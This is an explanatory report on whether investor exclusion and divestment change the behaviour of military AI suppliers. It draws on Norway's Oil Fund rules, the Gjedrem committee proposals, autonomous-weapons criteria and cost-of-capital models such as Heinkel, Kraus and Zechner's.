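# Do investor exclusions and divestment change the behaviour of military AI firms?

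## What investor exclusion is, and which companies supply military AI

Investor exclusion is the refusal of a pension fund, sovereign wealth fund or asset manager to hold the shares or bonds of particular companies. Investors have long excluded companies over weapons and tobacco, and more recently a few have sold their holdings in companies that supply artificial intelligence to armed forces. The asset manager Storebrand sold its stake in Palantir, a US data-analysis company, in 2024, and the Dutch pension fund ABP did the same in April 2026, according to the chronology in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*. Exclusion would change a company's behaviour if, for example, the company dropped a weapon, turned down a contract or wrote limits on use into its terms of sale because some investors refused to own it.

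Whether exclusion changes a company's behaviour is disputed, mainly because selling a share to another investor takes no money away from the company that issued it. Those who expect an effect expect an indirect one, through the share price and the terms on which the company can raise new money. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a finance paper on socially responsible investing, describes the usual hope that investors will shift their portfolios so that better-behaved firms get cheaper capital and grow faster, but it also notes recent evidence against this. Much of the doubt comes from *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), in which the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment on its present scale is unlikely to alter how companies operate. A defender of exclusion can accept their point about prices and still argue that public disgrace changes how companies behave.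 The question is harder to settle for military AI because governments are the main customers, private money is plentiful and the record of exclusions is only a few years long. Much of the available evidence concerns cluster munitions, nuclear weapons, coal and tobacco.

### Exclusion, divestment and engagement

People often use "exclusion" and "divestment" loosely, but the two can have different effects. An exclusion is a standing decision not to hold a company's shares or bonds. Investors usually record these decisions in an exclusion list, which they may or may not publish. Divestment is the sale of existing holdings for ethical or political reasons. A fund can therefore exclude a company without divesting from it. If the fund never owned the shares, adding the company to its list has no effect on the stock market.

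Investors compile exclusion lists by screening companies, which the investor network PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment) and two other industry bodies define as applying set criteria to decide whether an investment is permissible. Some criteria are product-based and exclude a company for what it makes, regardless of its conduct. For example, a fund might bar any firm that earns a tenth or more of its revenue from tobacco. Others are conduct-based and exclude a company for what it does or contributes to, such as human rights abuse or corruption. AI software is hard to fit into these categories because the same program can be used to plan a hospital's staffing or an army's air strikes.

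Engagement means that an investor keeps its shares and tries to change the company by talking to its managers, filing shareholder proposals (resolutions that all owners vote on at the annual meeting) and voting on directors. Investors often try this before they exclude a company. When Norway's finance ministry replaced the 2004 ethical rules for its oil-funded sovereign wealth fund, it allowed for other measures to be tried before exclusion where active ownership might lower the risk of further violations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New guidelines for responsible investment practices in the Government Pension Fund Global*. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund, which is the largest of its kind in the world. Its official name is the Government Pension Fund Global, but most people call it the Oil Fund.

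Investors who exclude give three different aims. One is to avoid complicity, that is, to keep one's own money and one's beneficiaries' money out of something wrong. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines* put the Oil Fund's duty this way: besides earning lasting returns, it should avoid being invested in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. Nothing in that wording promises that the companies will improve. (The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), which the ministry adopted in November 2025, open with a more modest purpose, to identify such companies.)

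Another aim is to reduce financial risk. A company with a bad reputation may lose contracts, face lawsuits or clash with a new government, and an investor may want to avoid the resulting losses. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre wrote to the New York State Common Retirement Fund in May 2026, the fund warned that Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement carried legal, operational and reputational risks that could hurt shareholder value. An investor with only this aim does not object to the company itself, and would presumably buy the shares again if they became cheap enough to make up for the risk.

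The third aim is to change the company's behaviour, and it is the only one whose success depends on what the company does next. A fund that sells to avoid complicity has succeeded once the sale goes through, and a fund that sells to avoid a loss can tell from its own returns whether it succeeded. Whether exclusion changes the behaviour of military AI firms therefore matters only to the third aim. If it doesn't, funds could still exclude these firms for the other two reasons.

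### Shares, bonds and the cost of capital

A share is part-ownership of a company, with a claim on its future profits and usually a vote. A bond is a tradable piece of a loan to a company, which pays interest and repays the loan on a fixed date. Companies raise money by selling new shares and bonds in the primary market. Investors then trade them among themselves in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing from those sales. When a pension fund announces that it has divested from a listed company, it has nearly always sold in the secondary market.

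Whether investors exclude a company's bonds or its shares matters because bonds fall due. A company that wants to maintain its debt must keep returning to lenders, while a profitable company may go decades without issuing new shares to raise money.

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require for funding a company. For debt, it is roughly the interest rate. For shares, it is about what shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk, even though the company doesn't have to pay them a fixed amount. Managers who invest shareholders' money for a lower return are wasting it, so new projects have to earn more than the cost of capital.

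Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a drone factory that will bring back $109 million after a year, a return of 9 per cent. If the cost of capital is 8 per cent, investors need $108 million back, which leaves $1 million, so the company builds the factory. If the cost of capital is 10 per cent, investors need $110 million back. The same factory would fall $1 million short, so the company doesn't build it.

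In the example, the cost of capital rises from 8 to 10 per cent, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the factory stops being profitable once the rise passes 100. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment as US investors now practise it changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. A rise of that size would take the drone company's cost of capital from 8 per cent to 8.0044 per cent, and the factory would go ahead. It would stop only projects with expected returns between those two figures, and nobody can forecast a factory's return that precisely. The estimate describes broad ethical selling across the US stock market, and concentrated selling of one small company's shares could have a different effect.

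### From a list to a company's decision

For exclusion to change a company through its finances, five things have to happen in order.

1. *List.* An investor adopts a rule that catches the company and puts the company on its list. A rule against cluster munitions does not reach a firm that writes targeting software.
2. *Sale.* The investor sells what it holds and buys no new issues. The more of the company the excluding investors own between them, the more there is to sell.
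3. *Price.* The sellers have to tempt other people into buying, and they do so by accepting a lower price. If buyers see the share as much like any other, a very small discount is enough.
4. *Cost of capital.* A buyer who pays less for the same expected profits earns a higher return. That higher return is what the company must now offer anyone who funds it, and if it issues new shares it gives away more of itself for each dollar.
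5. *Decision.* The company's managers find that some projects no longer pay, or that an objectionable line of business costs more in investor goodwill than it earns.

Exclusion changes a company's conduct only if every step in this process happens, so a measured fall in its share price is not by itself evidence that its conduct has changed.

The fifth link also covers two different mechanisms. In the first, which Berk and van Binsbergen describe, a higher cost of capital makes the company smaller, because fewer projects are worth funding and growth slows. This affects every project the company has, so the first one it cancels may be a civilian data centre, while the military contract survives because it has a government behind it. In the second, the company gives up the weapon or the contract so that the excluding investors will return. Managers would do this only if they knew which business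 the investors objected to, believed the investors would come back, and expected to gain more from their return than the company earns in profit on the contract.

Exclusion could also affect a company in two other ways that do not depend on its share price. The first is stigma, since a public exclusion by a respected fund may put off customers, recruits, lenders or politicians. Palantir has met this kind of reluctance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists a 2019 pledge by students at 17 universities not to work there, and a reported warning from British health officials in 2025 that the public's view of the company would limit the use of its software. It is unclear how much of this investors caused. The students signed their pledge the year before Palantir's shares began trading on the stock exchange, so a campaign can evidently produce stigma without an exclusion list.

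Investors can also try to influence a company by voting. Exclusion conflicts with this form of engagement, because an investor that has sold its shares can't vote at the annual meeting, and the buyer probably cares less about the issue than the seller did. For this reason, Berk and van Binsbergen advise socially minded investors to hold shares and use their control rights. But these investors can be outvoted. At Palantir's meeting in June 2026, shareholders defeated all three proposals before them, including one for a human rights impact assessment.

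### Who supplies military AI

A military AI firm sells AI software, models, computing services or autonomous weapons to armed forces. These firms get their money from very different sources, which determines where an investor can influence them through exclusion.

Palantir is the leading listed specialist in military AI. Investors can freely trade its shares and government work is central to its business, so exclusion lists have their best chance of affecting a company's decisions here. Its Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for US commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and attributed the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). ABP sold its Palantir shares during the same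 months. This doesn't show what Palantir would have done otherwise, but demand from its main customer was clearly not falling.

Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany make autonomous weapons or the software that steers them, and they have raised their money from venture capital funds and other private investors. Their shares are not traded on a stock exchange, so pension funds have little to sell. An investor can refuse to join a funding round, which withholds money from the company directly if nobody else supplies it. In June 2026 the US Air Force chose Anduril and the established drone maker General Atomics to build its first fleet of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry out strikes with little direction from the pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril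 for CCA Production* reported that the two companies are to deliver at least 150 of the drones between them by the end of the decade, and that Shield AI is one of three firms developing the software to fly them. The traditional arms makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman also compete for this work, and are among the six suppliers from which the Air Force can order such software.

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, the parent of Google, are a different sort of target because they earn most of their revenue from civilian customers and nearly every diversified fund owns them. They sell cloud computing and AI models to armed forces. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, signed agreements with these three companies and four others to run their AI on its classified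 networks. The department's own notice lists eight companies, adding Oracle. The networks include those at Impact Level 6, the level for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

The last group is the AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which develop general-purpose models and sell access to them. They have relied on very large sums from private investors and technology companies. Google is both a technology company and an AI laboratory, since it makes its own Gemini models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google and these three laboratories for prototypes with uses from logistics to warfighting, according to records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*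 (2026).

Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms. The company insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded their use for all lawful purposes and, early in 2026, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge found that designation illegal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but a second case was still open in September. By then, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

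The dispute began over Anthropic's own terms, and no exclusion list was involved. But it shows that a change at one firm may not change what an army gets. Anthropic held to limits that many ethical investors would welcome, and within months Maven's users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

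## How exclusion lists are drawn up, and why most military AI is not on them

Most investor exclusion rules cover products that an outsider can identify, such as cluster bombs, cigarettes and coal, and very little military AI fits that description. Investors can still exclude a software company for its conduct, but they have to investigate each company separately, and a finding against a large American company can provoke a political reaction. Norway's Oil Fund has faced both difficulties, and its case is unusually well documented because it published its rules and reasons for about two decades. In November 2025, Norway suspended all new ethical exclusions.

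### The Oil Fund's procedure until November 2025

Politicians set the criteria for exclusion. The finance ministry wrote the guidelines and parliament debated them, with advice from expert committees such as the Graver committee, which proposed the original system in 2003, and the Mestad committee, which reviewed it in 2020. Neither the fund's managers nor the Council on Ethics, the independent body that advised on exclusions, could add a criterion on their own.

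The Council, which had five members and a secretariat, looked for companies that met the criteria. The fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), so the Council could look closely at only a few of them. It relied on news reports, complaints from campaign groups and its own studies of industries where abuses are common. In conduct cases, it asked whether there was an unacceptable risk that a company was contributing to a serious violation or would do so in future. Under this test, the Council did not have to prove wrongdoing as a court would. Past misconduct was not a ground for exclusion if the company had since corrected it.

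When a case looked serious, the Council wrote to the company with questions and let it comment on a draft before recommending exclusion. A company could therefore change course before the fund sold anything, and never appear on the list. Such cases are hard to count, and judging the Oil Fund's influence by its list alone leaves them out.

Norges Bank's executive board made the final decision, a power it took over from the finance ministry in 2015. It could exclude the company, place it under observation or try engagement. If it chose exclusion, the managers sold all the shares before the bank published the decision and the Council's reasons. Otherwise, other traders could have sold ahead of the fund and lowered the price it received. Any fall in the share price on the day of the announcement therefore came from the news, not from the fund's selling.

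An exclusion had no end date. The Council checked from time to time whether the reason for it still held, and the bank could revoke the exclusion if, for example, the company had closed the offending business.

### Product-based and conduct-based criteria

Nobody has directly tested how product-based and conduct-based criteria perform on AI, but the Oil Fund's climate rules give some idea. In 2016 the fund gained a product-based criterion for coal, under which Norges Bank may exclude a company that mines more than 20 million tonnes a year or has more than 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. Anyone can look up these figures in an annual report. In the same year the fund gained a conduct-based criterion for unacceptably high greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody has ever set a threshold for "unacceptably high". *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the coal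 rule has led to more than 70 exclusions and the emissions rule to four, all of them Canadian companies. Some of that gap may only reflect how many coal companies there are, but a rule with a numerical threshold is also far easier to apply.

An exclusion rule for AI is hard to write because a ban on general-purpose servers and models would cover sales to civilian customers as well as armies. An investor could restrict the rule to military sales, but would then need to set a threshold for them, since nearly every large company sells something to a defence ministry.

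Thresholds in this kind of rule are usually a share of revenue. Suppose one company earns $4 billion a year, half of it from armed forces, and another earns $300 billion, $6 billion of it from armed forces. A 10 per cent threshold excludes the first company, at 50 per cent, but not the second, at 2 per cent, even though the second sells three times as much to the military. Such a rule might exclude Palantir, but it would not exclude the cloud companies.

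Targeting aids such as Palantir's Maven Smart System are closer to the weapon, and an investor might treat them as weapon components. The Oil Fund's weapons criterion did cover the makers of "key components", but it is hard to decide which components are key, even for hardware. MSCI's *Interpreting Controversial Weapons* (2026), an analysis from a company that sells indexes and screening data to investors, gives the example of a firm that builds the fuselage of an F-35A fighter, which can carry a missile with a controversial warhead. An investor has to decide whether to exclude the fuselage maker or only the company responsible for the complete weapon. With AI, one company may train the model, another may run it on its servers and a third may connect it to the army's data, and each can plausibly say that another company is responsible for the weapon.

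Conduct-based criteria avoid this problem because they apply whether or not a product also has peaceful uses. In December 2022 Norges Bank used them to exclude Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, from the Oil Fund because of the risk that the company was contributing to serious human rights violations by the governments that bought its products.

Conduct cases need evidence, and military AI produces little of it in public. A journalist can photograph a bulldozer knocking down a house, but when an officer queries a language model on a classified network, no outsider sees the question, the answer or what the officer did next, and the supplier may not either. The Council would have had to show that a particular company's service was connected to a particular pattern of violations, and both the company and its customer would have had reasons to keep quiet.

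### What investors count as a controversial weapon

Investors who exclude weapons makers often do so for making "controversial weapons", a term with no agreed list. MSCI notes that investors commonly mean weapons that treaties prohibit. In practice this has often meant some or all of cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, chemical and biological weapons, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect. The Oil Fund's criterion was broader. It covered weapons that violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use, and it listed nuclear weapons alongside these types.

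EU rules on sustainable funds use a shorter list. Under the disclosure rules, fund managers report their holdings in makers of anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. In 2025 the European Commission replaced the vaguer term "controversial weapons" in its climate benchmark rules with "prohibited weapons", defined as the same four types. The list does not include nuclear or autonomous weapons.

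Even a law that names the weapon leaves investors a good deal to decide. Italy's Law 220/2021 forbids financial firms to finance companies with any involvement in anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. It also requires firms to have an exclusion list, but the Italian authorities have published no official one, so each firm has to interpret "involvement" for itself. MSCI tried a narrow reading and a broad one. The broad reading, which takes in aircraft and other platforms that can deliver the weapons, caught 15 more companies, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Korea Aerospace Industries. (The choice made only a small difference to returns.)

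Under the Italian law, an investor would decide whether to exclude Lockheed Martin based on what its aircraft can carry, not its work on drone software. The Oil Fund excluded Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman over nuclear weapons. So a few suppliers of military AI are on exclusion lists, but for other products, and dropping their AI work would not get them removed.

Many European investors have been loosening their rules on defence. The Swedish bank SEB let some of its funds buy defence shares again in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors lifted its bans on makers of military equipment and on nuclear weapons work within the Non-Proliferation Treaty for many of its sustainable funds. The European Commission published a notice in December 2025 on how its sustainable finance rules apply to the defence sector. Sustainability funds once commonly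 excluded arms makers, but MSCI finds that some investors now regard these shares as consistent with preserving peace. Adding military AI to exclusion lists would therefore go against the trend towards looser rules.

### The status of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the one form of military AI that might fit a product-based criterion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) defines them as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. MSCI considers it uncertain whether investors will come to see them as controversial weapons, or whether governments will agree on restrictions.

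In 2020 the Mestad committee recommended that the Oil Fund's guidelines name lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that the weapons criterion was neutral about technology, so it should also cover the makers of any new type of weapon that broke humanitarian principles in normal use. The guidelines that followed still listed only the older types.

The Norwegian Red Cross raised the matter again in September 2026, when a new committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, was reviewing the fund's rules. In its letter, Norges Røde Kors' *Presiseringer og svar etter møte med Gjedrem-utvalget 7. august* (2026), the organisation asked for a criterion against autonomous weapons developed to operate without meaningful human control. Norway had told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law already forbids such weapons, so the request had a firm basis in Norwegian policy. The organisation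 also wanted to cover autonomous weapons designed for use against people, which the government had not called for a ban on.

The letter is unusually precise about software. It applies the criterion mainly to companies that make the finished weapon, but also to suppliers of software that performs the critical functions, namely identifying and selecting targets and making the final decision to use force. The criterion would probably cover a company that writes the control software for a drone that attacks on its own, but probably not Maven, because officers who use a targeting aid still make the final decision, at least on paper. The same limit applies to SIPRI's definition. Much of the AI that armed forces now buy helps people choose targets, so a criterion against autonomous weapons would not cover it.

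Autonomous weapons are also hard to identify in practice. Inspectors can recognise a cluster bomb by taking it apart, but whether a drone is autonomous may depend on a setting that its operator can change or on a later software update. The manufacturer can truthfully sell such a drone as a weapon with a human in control.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would help investors with some of this. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and undetectable fragments. Investors took those three from the treaty's protocols into their own exclusion lists, so they would probably add autonomous weapons if a new protocol covered them.

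The talks have been slow, but in 2026 the expert group agreed on some core principles, according to SIPRI, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. States still disagreed over whether the result should be legally binding, so the group's task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as its chair said at the opening of its last session (UN 2026 transcript). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another UN (2026) transcript, for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference to consider.

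The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments to act faster ten days earlier. Their joint appeal asked for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). At the time of the September report, investors therefore had an agreed set of elements to consult, but no prohibition to copy into an exclusion list.

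### From Caterpillar to the suspension

Norway's argument over the Oil Fund's exclusions began with nuclear weapons. In early 2025 the Progress Party and the Conservatives both wanted to open the fund to more of the defence industry, according to *Argumentasjonsnotat Oljefondet* (2025), a campaign memo against the change. Progress proposed in parliament that the fund be free to buy companies that make components for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives' party conference asked for the fund to have access to listed defence companies that matter to Norwegian and allied security.

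In the summer, campaigners criticised the fund for owning companies involved in Israel's war in Gaza, and in August Norges Bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar on the Council's advice. The Council's reason was that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully and on a large scale.

The decision matters for military AI because a bulldozer is a general-purpose product. Caterpillar sells its machines to builders worldwide, and the Council objected to what one customer did with them. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells cloud computing or a language model to an army.

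The US government objected strongly in early September. Senator Lindsey Graham raised the possibility of imposing tariffs on Norway and refusing visas to the people who run the fund. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, so Norway had much to lose from a quarrel. Some in Oslo also feared that the Council would next recommend selling the fund's shares in Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet over their services to Israel.

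Some Norwegian critics thought the rules too weak. In October 2025 ForUM (2025), a network of Norwegian development and environmental groups, complained of uneven assessments and high thresholds for exclusion, and asked the governing Labour Party for a thorough review. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, announced a review on 23 October, but on 4 November parliament voted to pause the Council's work. Labour had proposed the pause that same day, and it skipped the usual committee stage. Interim guidelines took effect on 7 November. Under them, neither the Council nor Norges Bank can exclude a company on ethical grounds, according to the timeline in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* by ICAN Norge, the Norwegian branch of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Earlier exclusions stayed in force.

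The government has since defended the change mainly as a way to protect the fund. Its annual white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Regjeringen, 2026), warns that other countries may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said that some investment decisions might raise confidence in the fund at home while weakening its position abroad (quoted in Devdiscourse).

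### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The Gjedrem committee delivered its report, *NOU 2026: 11*, on 15 October 2026. The committee wants to keep the Council on Ethics and the option of exclusion, but change how the council's work leads to an exclusion by the fund.

If the Council finds a risk of serious ethical violations, Norges Bank should generally first try to influence the company as an owner, and exclude it only if that fails. The Council would still assess companies independently but would no longer recommend a measure, leaving Norges Bank to choose between engagement and exclusion. NHH reports that the bank would also have to prepare and rehearse for conflicts that turn into war, so that it could respond quickly. It would still publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons.

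Norges Bank could already choose engagement under the old procedure, so the legal change is smaller than it may seem, but the practical change could be large. A public recommendation to exclude a company put the bank under pressure to follow it or explain why not, and the proposal would remove that pressure. But the fund would keep its vote while it tried to change the company's behaviour. The finance professor Ødegaard (2025), in the lecture slides *Ansvarlig forvaltning*, calls an investor who isn't an owner irrelevant to the company. For anyone who wants exclusion to change behaviour, the proposal at least makes the threat clearer, because the company hears the demand first and knows what will follow if it refuses. How effective the threat is depends on whether Norges Bank would ever carry it out.

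The committee would keep the nuclear weapons ban but exempt companies from nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are allied with Norway, which Tveitdal lists as the United States, Britain and France. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban*, published in August before the committee's report, reported that the fund could invest in 14 barred defence companies, together worth about $1 trillion, from 2027 if Norway lifted its restrictions.

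The old rule excluded companies for making nuclear weapons, whoever bought them, while the new one would also consider which country the weapons were for. If Norway ever added autonomous weapons to the criteria, the same exemption would be an obvious model, and it would cover most of the military AI firms in which the fund could realistically hold shares.

The committee also suggests that sales of generic products should not normally be grounds for exclusion when a customer uses them for serious violations, according to *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026), a critical opinion piece by a consultant. This would have made it harder to exclude Caterpillar, and it would protect suppliers from exclusion over most sales of cloud computing and off-the-shelf AI models to armed forces. A system built for military use, such as Maven, might not count as generic, and the word "normally"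 leaves Norges Bank some room to make exceptions. But the proposal would narrow the conduct-based criteria, which were the main way of getting a general-purpose supplier onto the list.

Neither NHH nor Tveitdal mentions a new criterion for autonomous weapons in summarising the main proposals.

### The cost of excluding the largest technology companies

According to the committee's mandate, Regjeringen's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the Oil Fund by law aims for the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, and responsible management has to fit within that aim. In practice the fund stays close to an index, a list of thousands of companies weighted by their market value. Leaving out one of the largest companies therefore affects how closely the fund follows the index, while the effect of leaving out a small one is minimal.

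Suppose a fund has $1 trillion in shares and excludes a technology company that makes up 4 per cent of its index, spreading the money over the rest. If the company returns 30 per cent the next year and everything else returns 10 per cent, the index returns 10.8 per cent and the fund only 10, a gap of $8 billion. If the company had made up 0.01 per cent of the index, the gap would have been $20 million. The fund would have beaten the index if the company had done worse than the rest, but its managers can't know that in advance. Excluding several technology giants at once would increase the risk, because their shares tend to move together.

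The committee accepts this concern. According to Tveitdal, it believes that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term return, and that financial considerations should sometimes outweigh ethical ones. Before excluding a company, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified. Schjerva calls this "too big to exclude". He points out that the committee sets no size at which the concern applies, so the bank would have wide discretion, and the companies with the most market power could get the most protection.

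Schjerva makes a similar complaint about politics. The committee notes that exclusions can provoke retaliation, citing Caterpillar, and that in the extreme case the fund could lose access to markets. If Norges Bank must weigh this risk, he argues, a powerful government can protect its companies just by making a credible threat. He seems right about the incentive. But the risk to Norway's savings existed before the committee wrote about it, and a bank that ignored it would be putting other people's pensions at risk.

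Index weight and the risk of political retaliation both discourage funds from excluding the main military AI companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are American companies with close ties to the Pentagon, and they are among the largest in any world index. Palantir has less weight in an index but at least as much political protection. An exclusion carries the least risk for a fund when the supplier is small and comes from a country that can't retaliate, and very few of the important military AI companies fit that description.

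### Reactions to the report

The nuclear proposal drew most of the anger. *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026) reports that the Norwegian Red Cross called it a deadly dangerous signal. The Greens, the Socialist Left and the head of Labour's own youth organisation attacked it, and the Liberals called it "enormously problematic". The Conservatives said only that the report was a good starting point. Only Progress was plainly in favour among the parties whose reactions appear in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

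Supporters argue mainly that Norway's position is inconsistent. The country belongs to NATO, whose defence rests partly on nuclear weapons, but Norway's fund cannot invest in the companies that make that deterrent credible. Stoltenberg called this a paradox. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party added that Norway buys defence equipment from companies it refuses to invest in. He also said that the fund exists to secure the welfare of future generations and should not be a tool of foreign policy.

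Norges Røde Kors had answered the point about purchases in its September letter, arguing that a state buys weapons to defend itself but invests to make money, so it can reasonably buy weapons it refuses to invest in. The Graver committee had drawn the same distinction two decades earlier. The distinction works well for ordinary arms such as fighter aircraft, but less well against Stoltenberg's argument, because the criterion rules out nuclear weapons for what they do in normal use, and Norway's defence depends on an ally's threat to use them. A supporter of the ban can reply that relying on a weapon for lack of a better option doesn't justify profiting from it.

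There is also an unresolved legal dispute over what the fund may hold. When parliament paused the Council's work, it asked the government to ensure that the fund's investments do not breach Norway's obligations under international law. In a joint submission, *Innspill fra norske sivilsamfunnsorganisasjoner til Gjedremutvalget*, civil society groups pointed out that neither the Graver nor the Mestad committee had examined how much freedom those obligations leave the fund, and urged the new committee to do so. If the law did forbid some holdings, Norges Bank could not keep them to protect returns or avoid American displeasure.

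The government has not yet adopted the proposals. Prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation, after which the government would make its own proposal. Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both reject the nuclear exemption. It could instead pass the exemption with Progress and the Conservatives, but that would put the budget talks at some risk. If the exemption passes, the Oil Fund could again buy Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

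## How selling shares is supposed to raise a firm's cost of capital

By excluding Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, the Oil Fund leaves other shareholders with more of the companies' risk, and in theory they will want a higher return for bearing it. Finance researchers broadly agree on this mechanism but disagree about the size of its effect. Plausible assumptions put the increase in a listed military AI firm's cost of capital anywhere from almost nothing to a few tenths of a percentage point, even if far more investors excluded the firm than do now.

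### Why buyers want a lower price

Suppose ten equally wealthy investors each own a tenth of a drone maker, and two of them sell on ethical grounds. The number of shares hasn't changed, so the other eight must now own an eighth each. If the company loses a big contract, each of them loses a quarter more than they would have before. They could already have held that much and chose not to, so they will take the extra shares only at a lower price.

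A lower share price means a higher return for new buyers. If investors expect a share to pay $8 a year indefinitely, a buyer at $100 earns 8 per cent a year. If the price drops to $97, the same $8 is a return of about 8.25 per cent. New projects now have to earn at least that much, because the company could instead buy back its own shares, which would give its owners 8.25 per cent. In this example, a 3 per cent fall in the share price raises the cost of capital, the return that new projects must earn, by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

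A low share price also affects companies that rarely issue shares. Berk told Gelfand (2021), in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, that most managers expect to return to the capital markets one day, and that a low share price will then make their investments more expensive to finance. He added that investors who also buy shares in acceptable companies lower those companies' cost of capital.

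### When a firm would choose to reform

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model and adds the option for a polluting firm to reform. The model has two kinds of investors, both of whom dislike risk. Neutral investors will buy any share, while green investors refuse to hold polluting firms. A polluting firm can pay a fixed cost to reform, after which green investors will hold it too. Managers maximise the share price, so a firm reforms only if its share price would rise by more than the reform costs.

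*The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (Schirnhofer, 2010), a thesis that Zechner supervised, sets out the equations and the main numerical case. Half the firms pollute. Each share is expected to pay $10 at the end of the period (the model has no currency, so dollars are used here for clarity). The returns of clean and polluting firms have a correlation of 0.5, and reform costs $0.50 a share. Without green investors, every share trades at $9.25, which gives an expected return of 8.1 per cent.

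Solving the equations with these numbers shows why firms reform only once there are enough green investors. If a tenth of investors are green, a reformed firm's shares would be worth about $0.42 more than a polluting firm's. Reform costs $0.50, so no firm reforms. If a quarter are green, the polluting share falls to about $9.13, its expected return rises to 9.6 per cent, and a reformed share would fetch about $9.63. The gap then equals the cost of reform, so any further increase in green investment makes the first firm reform. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner concluded that, on reasonable inputs, more than 20 per cent of investors would need to be green before any firm reformed. They estimated that at most 10 per cent were green at the time.

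Only some firms reform once green investors pass the threshold. Each firm that reforms gives green investors another firm's shares to buy and leaves neutral investors with fewer polluting shares to hold, so the price gap narrows and the next firm has less reason to reform. On the same numbers, with 40 per cent green investors, only 8 per cent of the polluting firms would reform.

The cost of reform matters a great deal when the model is applied to military AI. In the example, reform costs about 5 per cent of the share price, which might be realistic for fitting a filter to a chimney. A company that gave up its military customers would lose the profit from them, which for a specialist such as Palantir would probably be far more than 5 per cent of its value. If the cost in the model doubles to $1 a share, the threshold rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent of investors. A large cloud company with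 a small military business would have a lower threshold because it could reform more cheaply.

### How large the effect is

Berk and van Binsbergen used the same mechanism to estimate how much exclusion changes the cost of capital. They compared a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold the targeted firms, and they found a close approximation for the difference:

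*Rise in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × (excluding wealth ÷ remaining wealth) × targeted firms' share of the market × (1 − correlation²)*

The market risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset. The correlation measures how closely the targeted firms' returns follow those of the rest of the market, where 1 means they move exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. Strictly, the formula gives the increase in the gap between the targeted firms' cost of capital and other firms'.

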